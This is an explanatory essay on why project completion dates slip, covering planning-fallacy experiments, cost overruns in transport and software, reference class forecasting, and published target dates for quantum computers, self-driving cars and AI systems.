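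People rarely time their everyday tasks, and the next task is usually different from the last. König and colleagues therefore gave 63 students two unrelated tasks, assembling an 81-piece Lego bird and coloring in a dinosaur. Everyone predicted how long each task would take. After the first task, half of the students also had to estimate how long it had taken them. Those students underestimated the second task less than the others did, even though nobody had told them their actual time on the first. Noticing that they had misjudged the first task seems to have made them a little more careful about the second.

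In a small trial run of the Lego task, 19 people predicted they would take 16.7 minutes on average, but they took 25.3. Afterward, they thought they had taken 22.6. Their predictions were 34% too short, but their memories were only 11% too short. If people remember most tasks about that well, faulty memory would account for roughly a third of the prediction error. It also wouldn't explain the tutorial experiment, where the students' memories of past assignments would have made them too pessimistic.

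König has also tested an anchoring explanation, in which people start from the length of an earlier task and adjust too little. This would lead them to underestimate a long task that follows a short one and overestimate a short task that follows a long one. In his experiment with a catalogue search, people underestimated their time if they had first seen a low number and overestimated it if they had first seen a high one. A general tendency toward optimism would not produce the overestimates.

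### Forgotten steps

Kruger and Evans (2004) thought that people underestimate how long a task will take because they picture it as a whole and overlook some of its parts. When people first listed the parts of a task, such as preparing for a date, their predictions became longer and less biased.

Other researchers have had less success. MacDonald describes an experiment by Byram, who asked people how long it would take to put together a computer stand. Neither listing possible surprises nor estimating each part separately significantly changed their answers. According to the research reviewed in *Backward planning*, listing the parts helps less when there are few of them, when they look easy, or when the task is far in the future. The last condition suggests that breaking a twenty-year forecast into steps would do less to improve it. A detailed plan can even make people more optimistic, because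 it gives them a vivid picture of the work going well.

In *Backward planning*, the psychologists Jessica Wiese, Roger Buehler and Dale Griffin tested a method that project managers often recommend, in which the planner lists the steps from the finished job back to the present. In four experiments, people who planned this way predicted later finishing dates than people who planned forward or in any order they liked.

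Only the last experiment checked when people finished. Participants recruited online chose a project of their own, such as renovating a bathroom, with a firm deadline within two weeks. Among the 125 who reported finishing, forward planners finished 1.9 days later than they had predicted, compared with 1.2 days for people given no instructions about direction and 0.2 days for backward planners.

The researchers credit this to more realistic predictions, but backward planning may also, or instead, have helped people do the work earlier. The backward planners finished an average of 2.6 days before the deadline, compared with 1.8 days for people with no instructions, while the two groups' predictions were only 0.2 days apart. The difference in finishing times was not statistically significant, but it accounts for most of the backward planners' advantage over the group with no instructions.

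People can make a predicted date come true by getting the work done sooner. In an overview for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Buehler recommends committing to do particular parts of a task at particular times, because people who do this are more likely to carry out their plans. A company's target can have the same effect if it makes the engineers start earlier.

The final experiment also asked people how many hours they would spend on their projects. On average, they predicted 17.4 hours and spent 17.3, but they still finished more than a day late, presumably because other things got in the way.

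### Short jobs and long ones

König and colleagues write that research has "almost universally found" that tasks take longer than people predict. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen disagree in *Time Predictions* (2018). For a review published in 2012, they searched the research systematically and found no general tendency to predict too little or too much time. In the studies that reported accuracy, predictions were typically wrong by 20–30%.

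Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen mainly study how many hours of work a job needs, while Buehler and colleagues asked when it would be done. The people in the backward planning experiment estimated their working hours accurately but were too optimistic about when they would finish. Research on working hours can therefore find no bias even if most projects finish late. A predicted date for a quantum computer is a completion date, and such predictions are more often too optimistic than estimates of working hours.

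People also tend to overestimate how long small tasks will take and underestimate how long large ones will take. Laboratory tasks are usually short and give little opportunity for anything to go wrong, and predictions for them were unbiased on average. König and colleagues chose tasks longer than 12.5 minutes because earlier research had found underestimation only above that length. In software development, which is notorious for delays, predictions for small tasks were unbiased or too long, but the median overrun was about 20% for projects of at least 100 working hours.

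The consequences of being wrong also affect whether people guess too early or too late. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that people overestimate how long a task will take when finishing late would cause problems, for example when hungry customers are waiting for food. A developer who expects more punishment for a missed date than reward for an early one might therefore announce a date that is too late.

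If there is no general bias, the belief that everything runs late needs another explanation. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out that a job predicted to take two hours can run six hours over but can't finish six hours early. Over a lifetime, the hours lost to overruns will probably exceed the hours gained from jobs that finished early, and people remember the worst overruns best. They also suggest that people are more likely to start projects whose length they have underestimated.

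### Programmers and AI tools

Professionals can also misjudge their own working time after the work is done. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, showed this with a randomized trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. After the trial, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

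The programmers forecast the difference between two ways of working, not a completion date, so this isn't an example of the planning fallacy. Their error fits the faulty-memory account better, because they misjudged work they had just finished. Economists forecast a time saving of 39% and machine learning experts 38%, so both groups were more optimistic than the programmers. Buehler's observers had been more cautious than the people doing the work, but they had a record of similar assignments to go on, whereas nobody had a comparable record for AI tools.

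The slowdown is now a historical result about the tools of early 2025. METR ran a second experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, though the estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less time, also with a range that included no saving. METR suspected that the true savings were larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they would have wanted it for. The programmers had overestimated how much AI would help them in 2025, but using their slowdown to predict the following year's results would probably have led to the opposite error.

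### From a two-week assignment to a twenty-year program

The students in these experiments had no investors to impress and no project to get approved, yet they were over-optimistic even when they knew that someone would check. A research team could therefore honestly believe in a date that is much too early. The experiments don't provide a single multiplier for estimating the size of its error, because the students took 64% longer than predicted on their theses, 84% longer on a week's school work, and 24% longer on the tutorial when they had no reminder of the past.

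Errors grow with the length of the task. In the tutorial experiment, predictions were wrong by an average of 1.1 days when students had one week and 2.7 days when they had two. In both cases, the average error was a little over a quarter of the time the students took. If the proportion stayed the same, a twenty-year program would miss its date by five or six years. But twenty years is about 500 times longer than two weeks, and nobody has run an experiment that could show whether the proportion holds over that length of time.

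The students also had advantages that a research program lacks. They had all written assignments before and knew this one could be done. Most had a deadline that pushed them to finish, whereas a laboratory can usually postpone its own. The average completion times omit the students who never finished, though these were too few to affect the results much. No such average could be calculated for a field in which nobody has yet built the machine, because every project would be omitted.

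Research teams also differ from students in that they plan together. The British Psychological Society describes a 2005 study by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin in which people estimated completion times in groups. Group members tended to focus on encouraging factors, such as their own skill and their teammates' apparent ability. The researchers suggested combining forecasts made separately by individuals instead of having a group discuss the date.

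One of the few earlier studies that Buehler and colleagues found, Kidd (1970), is closer to an engineering program. Kidd compared engineers' predictions of how long equipment overhauls in power stations would take with the time that teams of technicians took. The engineers consistently predicted too little time. According to MacDonald, even the upper ends of their 95% confidence ranges were too short. The overhauls were of existing equipment, so the engineers had far more information than anyone predicting when the first large fault-tolerant quantum computer will be built.

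## Records of large projects that ran late

Roads, railways and software systems take years to build, and researchers can use their accounts to compare final costs with original budgets. The best of these records cover money, so they are only indirect evidence about delays.

### Transport projects

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final construction costs of 258 transport projects with their budgets at the time of the decision to build, adjusting for inflation. Costs exceeded the budget in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%. Railways went over by 45% on average, bridges and tunnels by 34%, and roads by 20%. Overruns did not shrink over the 70 years the records covered.

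The database later grew to 806 transport projects and then to 2,062 projects of more kinds. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, report that the original findings held up. They included every project with reliable data, which is not a random sample. They think the true overruns are probably larger, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad projects have reason to hide theirs. This is plausible, but nobody can check it without data from the missing projects.

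### Software projects and their extreme overruns

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 information technology projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and cost $56.5 billion in total. Most went over budget by fairly little, but a few went over by enormous amounts. Large overruns followed a power law, meaning that the share of projects with overruns above *x* was proportional to *x*^(−α), where α is a constant. If α were 2, for instance, overruns above 400% would be a quarter as common as overruns above 200%.

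Under a normal distribution, or bell curve, overruns become rare much faster as they get larger. In an earlier survey of 89 software projects, the average cost overrun was 10%, with a standard deviation of 46%. If overruns followed a bell curve with those values, only about one project in 50,000 would have an overrun of more than 200%. But a study of only 72 projects included one with an overrun of 525%.

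The researchers suggest that extreme overruns happen because the parts of a computer system depend on one another. In their simulation, a problem in one component could spread to others in a chain reaction. They also had schedules for some of the projects, and those delays followed a power law too. This makes the average delay hard to estimate from a small sample, because one more extreme project can change it a lot.

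Their review of earlier research includes several studies that recorded delays. All of them compare the outcome with the original plan.

| Software projects studied | Average cost overrun | Average delay, as a share of planned time |
|---|---|---|
| 89 projects at 89 firms | 10% | 23% |
| 72 projects at 23 organizations | 67% | 22% |
| 32 projects at 5 organizations | 28% | 22% |
| 106 projects at one company | not given | about 100% |

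The ratio of delay to cost overrun varied between these studies. At the 89 firms, the average delay was more than twice the average cost overrun, while in the study of 72 projects the average delay was a third of the average cost overrun. The single company's projects took twice as long as planned on average, and the worst ran nearly 700% over. In a study of 42 projects, the median delay was only 6%.

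### An overrun depends on the starting estimate

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a report on 31 large road projects in Norway. The average overrun was 0% against the budgets at project start, and the worst was 37%. But the roads cost 53% more on average than the first estimates parliament received when deciding whether to go ahead, and the worst cost 137% more. Nearly all of the increase happened before work began, so the later budgets already included it.

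Norwegian projects still in planning show the same pattern. *Cost Escalation before the Formal Decision to Build* (Welde, 2018) followed 38 road and rail projects from one national transport plan to the next, four years later, and found that their estimated costs rose by an average of 49%. The estimate for the Rogfast undersea road tunnel rose from 3.4 billion to 16.8 billion kroner over 15 years, after adjusting for inflation. But the planned tunnel also became longer, deeper and wider, and went from two lanes in one tube to four lanes in two tubes, so it is hard to say how much of the increase was due to error in the first estimate.

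The right baseline for measuring an overrun depends on the question. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors use the budget at the decision to build because they want to know whether decision makers had accurate information. Their critics Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at the signing of the contract, which is a better test of the contractor. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) measures 111 Norwegian projects against parliament's formal funding decision and reports better results than most international studies. This reflects well on how Norway carries out projects, but it doesn't test the earlier estimates that got those projects into the plan.

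How late a project ran depends on the planned date chosen for comparison. Early plans for the James Webb Space Telescope had it launching in 2007. NASA later committed to June 2014, then revised the date to October 2018, and launched the telescope in December 2021. It was about fourteen years late by the first date, seven by the second and three by the third. A laboratory that postpones its target every year will appear to be on time if people compare the result only with the last date it gave.

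### Optimism, lying or a changed project

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded in 2002 that lying best explained the overruns. They cited the lack of improvement in estimates over the decades and argued that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost. The second argument counts against random mistakes but not against the planning fallacy, which consistently makes estimates too low. Even random errors can produce mostly overruns if clients choose the lowest bids, an effect known as the winner's curse.

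Interviews provide more direct evidence of lying. The planning scholar Martin Wachs interviewed people who had worked on American transit projects, and many told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimate and raised the passenger forecast for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project turned out badly, the politician publicly blamed the staff's forecasts. A planner in a later study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues said that planners often know that a budget is too low and that a higher one would reduce the chance of national funding.

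Some planners have admitted to lying, but how many lie is unknown. In one survey that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, 66% of information technology professionals admitted to having lied about cost or time predictions. In another, professionals said deliberate distortion was rare. Both samples were small. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen conclude that lying certainly happens, but that nobody has shown it to be the main cause of predictions that are too short.

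Private investors can receive misleading estimates too. When the company behind the Channel Tunnel sold shares in 1987, it told investors in its prospectus that 10% would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this deception because the prospectus presented a best case as a likely one, but the directors may have believed the estimate.

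Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui blame overruns on changes of scope and the complexity of large projects rather than on the planning fallacy. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on flawed methods. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that scope changes happen but are not the root cause, because planners know that projects grow and still fail to allow for it. They also point out that 95% of the 58 Australian projects in Love's own data had overruns, even when measured from the contract.

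This reply is right about predictable growth. If nearly every tunnel gets longer and wider during planning, the first estimate should allow for that. The reply is less convincing when the public later decides to buy something better. Welde notes that people have become more willing to pay to avoid environmental and social harm, a change that a planner could hardly have included in an estimate decades earlier.

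Large overruns are not universal. Chapman found that cost overruns on Swedish road and rail projects were typically 2.7%, and questioned whether optimism and deliberate misrepresentation are as widespread as Flyvbjerg believes. But Swedish estimates, like Norwegian ones, tend to rise during planning and are about right by the time construction starts.

### Evidence that could separate the causes

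The most direct test of deception would be to compare a public estimate with a private one made at the same time. If an employer announced that a project would take five years while its engineers privately expected eight, the announcement was misleading or at least a stretch target. Engineers who also expected five years were honestly optimistic. Researchers seldom have access to private estimates, although lawsuits and public inquiries sometimes reveal them.

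Another approach is to check whether estimates change when incentives change. American states receive most highway money by formula, while rail projects often compete for grants or votes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that this difference in funding may explain why roads have smaller overruns than railways. But railways and tunnels may also be harder to estimate for technical reasons.

Norway is a somewhat better test case because outside consultants now check the estimates for large road projects. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) found that these checks reduced cost overruns, but that the authorities' own estimates became systematically too high instead of more accurate. A fixed tendency toward optimism would not have reversed so easily. The authorities may have stopped deliberately understating costs once someone was checking, or they may have just become more cautious, so the result doesn't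 prove that they had lied before.

An analyst could test the scope explanation by estimating what the original design would have cost at the time of construction. If that cost matches the first estimate, the overrun came from changes to the project. The analyst would then need to check whether similar projects usually change in the same way. The scope of a new technology project can also shrink, as when a company meets its predicted date by counting a less capable machine as a success.

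### Reference class forecasting in practice

Whatever causes the overruns, a forecaster can correct for them using the record of past projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues turned Kahneman and Tversky's idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting, which the UK Department for Transport adopted as official guidance in 2004. It works like this for a project that its planners expect to take ten years:

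1. Collect similar past projects, with the time that planners predicted at the same stage and the time each project took.
2. Calculate each project's delay as a percentage of its predicted time, and put the delays in order. Suppose ten projects had delays of −5, 0, 5, 10, 15, 25, 40, 60, 90 and 200%.
3. Decide how much risk of being late is acceptable.
4. Find the delay that matches that risk, and add it to the planners' estimate.

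The median delay for these projects was 20%, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, so a 50% chance of finishing on time requires allowing twelve years. Eight of the ten had delays of 60% or less, so an 80% chance requires sixteen years. The average delay was 44%, well above the median, because one project ran so late. Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend using the average for someone who manages many projects, since early finishes can offset late ones. Someone with a single large project usually wants at least an 80% chance of finishing on time.

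The procedure follows Kahneman and Tversky's suggestion of predicting the overrun instead of the total. It only works if the past estimates were made at the same stage as the one being corrected. In Norway, a forecaster who used overruns measured from the estimate at project start would add nothing to a road's first estimate, although past overruns measured from first estimates suggest adding about half.

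The new guidance was first used in practice in Edinburgh in October 2004. The business case for a tram line put the cost at £320 million, including a 25% allowance for unforeseen costs. Using the guidance, the consulting engineers Ove Arup and Partners Scotland calculated that the city needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. They warned that even these figures were probably too low, because the project had not yet reached the decision to build.

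The tram opened in 2014, three years late, and cost £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. The comparison is rough because the tram as built did not match the line planned in 2004. Even so, the reference class forecast was far too low, though closer than the business case. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that one project in five should exceed an 80% forecast, and that the planners later went back to conventional estimates. Both points are fair, but they also mean that Edinburgh is not evidence that the method works.

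A better test is to compare forecasting methods across many projects, as Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke did in 2016 with real construction projects. They found that reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite this result and count about a dozen independent evaluations in the method's favor. Flyvbjerg helped develop the method, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but Batselier and Vanhoucke's result is encouraging because it covers time as well as cost. Their result applies to construction, where similar past projects are plentiful.

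### Machines that nobody has built before

Projects using new technology may overrun by more. In the 2002 transport data, high-speed railways overran by more than any other kind of railway, and tunnels by more than bridges, but the samples were too small for these differences to be statistically significant. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also reviewed several hundred other projects, including power plants, aerospace systems and weapons, and found them at least as prone to cost overruns as transport projects. The supersonic airliner Concorde cost 12 times as much as predicted.

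Delays can be very long. Construction of Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, the first nuclear reactor of a new European design, began in 2005. The owner expected it to start operating in 2009, but regular electricity production began only in 2023. The project took more than four times as long as planned, even though engineers had run similar reactors for decades and there was little doubt that this one could work. Famous cases like this one do not show how long the average delay is, because people remember them for being extreme.

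Researchers may not know whether their goal is achievable at all. The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to compress a small capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. The laser was finished in 2009, and the researchers aimed to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. They did not get more fusion energy out of a capsule than the laser had put in until December 2022. The laser was already built throughout those ten extra years, but the fuel had not compressed as well as computer simulations had predicted, and the researchers had to find out why.

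Discoveries can also bring a date forward. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to take 15 years, and its leaders declared it complete in 2003, two years early, helped by much faster sequencing methods. This met the project's own goal, but about 8% of the genome was still missing, and other researchers did not fill in most of that until 2022, 17 years after the planned finish.

A quantum computing or AI program involves both construction and research. Data centers and chip factories are similar enough to other construction projects for a reference class to give a useful completion date. Records of road and railway projects are much less useful for predicting how long it will take to find a better error-correcting code or a new way to train a model. Researchers can discover midway that they need only a tenth of the resources they planned for, or that no known method will work,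 which rarely happens in construction.

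## Target dates set by quantum computing and AI developers

The comparison below includes a target, whether met or missed, if its developer published it in advance, gave a date, and described a result that outsiders could check. Each target is scored on its original wording, even if the developer later changed the goal.

This rule excludes promises to transform an industry, which are too vague to check, and promises for "the next generation", which have no date. The sample isn't random, because famous failures are easier to find than targets that a company met quietly. The tables are therefore better evidence of how developers miss dates than of how often they miss them.

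### Government goals for 2007 and 2012

In 2002 a panel of 18 researchers set five-year and ten-year goals for quantum computing on behalf of the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for US intelligence agencies. The second version of the panel's plan is ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004). The panel's goal for 2007 was for researchers to encode one logical qubit in several physical ones, correct its errors repeatedly, and transfer its state to another set of qubits.

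The panel correctly estimated that the 2007 goal would take about ten physical qubits, but it set the date too early. In 2011 a team in Innsbruck repeatedly corrected one of the two kinds of error that affect a qubit. In 2021 a team at Honeywell did so for both kinds, on a machine with ten qubits. Error correction therefore came four years late if correcting one kind is enough to meet the goal, and about fourteen years late if both are required.

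The goal for 2012 was a concatenated code, which nests one error-correcting code inside another. Boulant, Viola and colleagues had built a small one by 2005, using four atomic nuclei in a molecule. This met the goal's literal wording seven years early, but with a technique that the panel thought unsuitable for large machines. The panel had also said that the 2012 machine should have about 50 physical qubits and run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits, using every operation that fault tolerance requires. Nobody came close to that until the early 2020s.

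The panel called its goals "a desired outcome, not a prediction", so missing them doesn't prove that its members believed anything false. But they also wrote that it was "realistic to predict" small-scale fault tolerance within a decade, and that forecast was too early. Other researchers seem to have shared their optimism. Most comments the panel received described the goals as ambitious but attainable. In 2004 the panel considered aiming for something more advanced by 2012, but decided against it because concentrating on fewer approaches might take money from better ones.

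### Company targets for quantum computers

In 2016 *New Scientist* reported that Google hoped to demonstrate quantum supremacy, an older name for quantum advantage, by the end of 2017. Google announced its 53-qubit experiment in October 2019, nearly two years late.

Two companies did worse with targets they set in 2018. Rigetti, a small hardware company, announced in August that it would deploy a 128-qubit machine within twelve months. In early 2022 its largest machine had 80 qubits, on two joined chips. Julie Love, a director at Microsoft, told the BBC that the company would have a commercial quantum computer within five years. Microsoft was counting on a new type of qubit that was expected to make far fewer errors. In 2021 physicists working with the company retracted a paper that had seemed to show the effect these qubits depend on, and Microsoft had no commercial machine by the end of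 2023.

PsiQuantum, which builds its qubits from light, told the *Financial Times* in 2021 that it expected to have a commercial quantum computer by 2025. In 2024 it agreed with Australian governments on a later date, the end of 2027, for a machine in Brisbane, and it did not have a commercial quantum computer by 2025.

IBM has the best record of meeting its target dates. IBM (2020) planned chips with 127 qubits in 2021, 433 in 2022 and 1,121 in 2023, and it introduced all three on time. The last, Condor, arrived in December 2023, when IBM also extended its plans into the 2030s. In November 2025 IBM showed that ordinary computing hardware could decode errors in less than 480 nanoseconds, fast enough to keep up with a quantum computer. It had planned this for 2026, and described the result as "a full year ahead of schedule" in a press release reprinted as I-Connect007's *IBM Introduces Next-Generation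 Quantum Processors and Breakthrough Software for Fault-Tolerant Computing*.

IBM also never delivered a system it had promised for 2025. In May 2022 the company said the system would link three 1,386-qubit processors, called Kookaburra, for a total of 4,158 qubits, according to insideHPC's *IBM Quantum Promises 4,000-Qubit Processor in 2025, Envisions ‘Quantum-Centric Supercomputing’* (2022).

The targets of IonQ, which makes trapped-ion machines, are harder to score because the company changed its measure in 2022. Its December 2020 roadmap used "algorithmic qubits", roughly the number of qubits that a machine can use effectively in one computation. IonQ aimed for 35 in 2024 and 64 in 2025, and announced that it had reached both early. Under the 2020 definition, the number for a machine without error correction was the base-2 logarithm of its quantum volume, a standard test of how large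 a computation a machine can run reliably. Such a machine would have needed a quantum volume of 2⁶⁴ to reach 64 algorithmic qubits, but the record in September 2025 was 2²⁵, held by Quantinuum. The newer measure uses practical algorithms, which may make it more informative, but results on it don't show whether IonQ met its original targets.

| Target | Set | Due | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
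| Repeated error correction of a logical qubit | 2002 | 2007 | 4 years late for one kind of error, about 14 for both | ARDA |
| Concatenated code on about 50 qubits | 2002 | 2012 | Small version early, full version about a decade late | ARDA |
| Quantum supremacy | 2016 | 2017 | Nearly 2 years late | *New Scientist* |
| Commercial quantum computer | 2018 | 2023 | Missed | Microsoft, to the BBC |
| 128-qubit machine | 2018 | 2019 | Missed | Rigetti |
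| 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits | 2020 | 2021, 2022, 2023 | All met | IBM |
| 64 algorithmic qubits | 2020 | 2025 | Met only under a new definition | IonQ |
| Commercial quantum computer | 2021 | 2025 | Missed | PsiQuantum, to the *Financial Times* |
| 4,158-qubit system | 2022 | 2025 | Missed | insideHPC |
| Real-time error decoding | 2025 | 2026 | Met a year early | I-Connect007 |

### The machines due in 2029

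IBM plans to finish a fault-tolerant quantum computer called Starling in 2029. It should run 100 million operations on about 200 logical qubits, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*, published in late November 2026. IBM gave the same date and size in December 2023. The 2029 date also doesn't look like a delay from 2020, when IBM wrote that a fault-tolerant machine felt achievable within the coming decade.

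IBM has also published intermediate milestones, so a delay could show up before 2029. IBM (2025) planned a chip called Loon for 2025 to test the long on-chip connections that its error-correcting code needs. In 2026 a redesigned Kookaburra should store and process encoded information, and in 2027 a system called Cockatoo should entangle two Kookaburra modules. IBM delivered Loon on time. Kookaburra's deadline is the end of December 2026, so it is too early to count it as missed.

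IBM has made progress on the supporting hardware. In August 2026, IBM (2026) joined two refrigeration modules and cooled them as one, which is necessary because Starling's chips won't fit in a single refrigerator. It has also linked two of its current Nighthawk processors. Dotson (2026) reports in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations* that these links transferred quantum information with 99.4% fidelity, compared with a target of 99.9%. The links therefore make six times as many errors as IBM wants.

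The best Nighthawk available in late 2026 runs about 7,500 operations on 120 physical qubits. Starling would run about 13,000 times as many. To achieve this, IBM needs error correction to work on a scale that nobody has yet shown, because improving its physical qubits won't be enough. The good record of its chips is therefore only partly relevant to Starling.

In October 2026, IBM entered the third stage of a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which independent experts test whether a company can build a fault-tolerant machine (IBM, 2026). DARPA wants to find out whether any design can be worth more than it costs to run by 2033, four years after IBM's target date.

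Google also has a target of 2029, which it set in 2021, for a useful error-corrected machine. It expected to need about a million physical qubits. The year before, Hartmut Neven, who leads the work, had given 2030 as the date for a million-qubit machine, as Fortune (2020) reported. In December 2024 Google introduced Willow, a 105-qubit chip on which larger error-correcting codes gave more reliable logical qubits. This result was essential, but it was only the second of six milestones on Google's roadmap.

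The blogger amithagar, in *Fifty-one Quantum Scientists Just Admitted*, describes a position paper by Masoud Mohseni, formerly of Google, and 50 co-authors. They plotted the experiments that led to Willow against a line rising to a million qubits by 2030. The actual qubit counts were about a hundredth of what the line required, and continuing at the same pace would delay the million-qubit machine by several decades. Mohseni and his co-authors still thought a useful machine was possible between 2030 and 2035 if the industry changed how it makes chips. The number of qubits required can also fall, as it did for IBM, so Google may not need a million. But to meet its target as first described, Google would need to progress much faster after 2024 than it did before.

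### Chess champions and thinking machines

AI researchers were predicting dates for AI milestones decades before anyone tried to build a quantum computer. In a November 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Computers would also write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The chess and theorem predictions are the easiest to check.

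These forecasts covered a whole field, but Simon and Newell were writing a chess program at the time, so they were also predicting the success of their own kind of work. By 1967 the best program played about as well as an ordinary tournament amateur. IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, about thirty years after the predicted date. A reasonable date for the theorem is 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. Computers had helped prove the four-color theorem in 1976, but people devised that proof and used the machine to check its many cases.

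In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recalled that people used to expect a computer chess champion in ten years, and that ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. This was his example of Hofstadter's law, a joke that a complex task always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. The law isn't literally true, since it would mean that no margin is ever large enough, and IBM finished its decoder ahead of schedule.

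Hofstadter was right in 1979 that a computer champion was more than ten years away. But he guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and Deep Blue could do little besides play chess. Hofstadter made the opposite mistake from Simon, by thinking that a machine would have to solve a much harder problem first.

In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do. His prediction was about technical capability, not job losses. Machines could not do all of that work in 1985 and still cannot in 2026, although AI can now do much more of it than it could two years ago.

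Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, often appears beside Simon in lists of failed predictions. In a 1967 book, he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine as intelligent as the average person in three to eight years, but Minsky said he had been misquoted. The table omits the first prediction because it has no exact date and the second because it would be unfair to score him on words he denied. The 1967 prediction was still too early on any ordinary meaning of "generation".

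### Cars that drive themselves

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, began giving selected members of the public trial rides in Phoenix in April 2017. Those rides can count as meeting his prediction, although an employee sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, which is closer to what most people would have understood Brin to mean.

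Car companies set more definite targets. In 2016 Ford promised to put cars without steering wheels or pedals into commercial service in 2021. It missed the date, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed the company that was developing the technology. In 2017 General Motors planned to start a commercial driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise started a small service in San Francisco in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding it two years later.

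Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. In April 2019 he said that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Tesla began a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, according to Harvey (2025) in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. It also wanted an AI that could handle whole research projects by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the company might "totally fail".

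On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had met the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as an AI that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Agents had generally become more successful at the tasks researchers gave them, but over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

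Needing supervision isn't necessarily a failure, since human interns need it too. The problem is that OpenAI had not published a test beforehand. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and announced the result. To score itself fairly, OpenAI could have published a set of research tasks in 2025 and the success rate needed to pass.

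OpenAI may also have made its goal easier. Six months before the deadline, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026) described the goal as a system that would run experiments on its own and make small scientific discoveries, which is more ambitious than doing well-defined tasks under human direction. But AI Productivity is a secondary source, and "intern-level" was always a modest description. OpenAI's tools clearly do the kind of work an intern might do, so OpenAI probably met the goal on a reasonable reading.

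The March 2028 goal will be harder to meet, if only because of how it is defined. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, whereas in September 2026 people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

| Target | Set | Due | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | About 30 years late | Simon and Newell |
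| Important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | About 29 years late | Simon and Newell |
| Machines able to do any human work | 1965 | 1985 | Missed, still not achieved | Simon |
| Self-driving cars for ordinary people | 2012 | 2017 | Supervised trials on time, driverless rides 3 years late | Brin |
| Tesla drives itself across the US | 2016 | 2017 | Missed | Musk |
| Cars without steering wheels in service | 2016 | 2021 | Missed, then abandoned | Ford |
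| Driverless taxi service in big cities | 2017 | 2019 | Small service about 3 years late | General Motors |
| A million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | Missed | Musk |
| Automated research intern | 2025 | September 2026 | Met by the company's own measurements | OpenAI |

### How late the late ones were

A three-year delay is more serious for a one-year target than for a twenty-year one, so it helps to compare delays by dividing the time each goal took by the time its developer allowed. Google allowed about 16 months for quantum supremacy and took 38, or 2.4 times as long. Simon and Newell allowed ten years for a computer to become chess champion, and it took 39 and a half, or about 4 times as long. Driverless rides took 1.6 times as long as the five years Brin allowed, and Cruise's taxis took a little over twice as long as planned. On the strict reading, ARDA's error-correction goal took more than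 3 times as long as planned.

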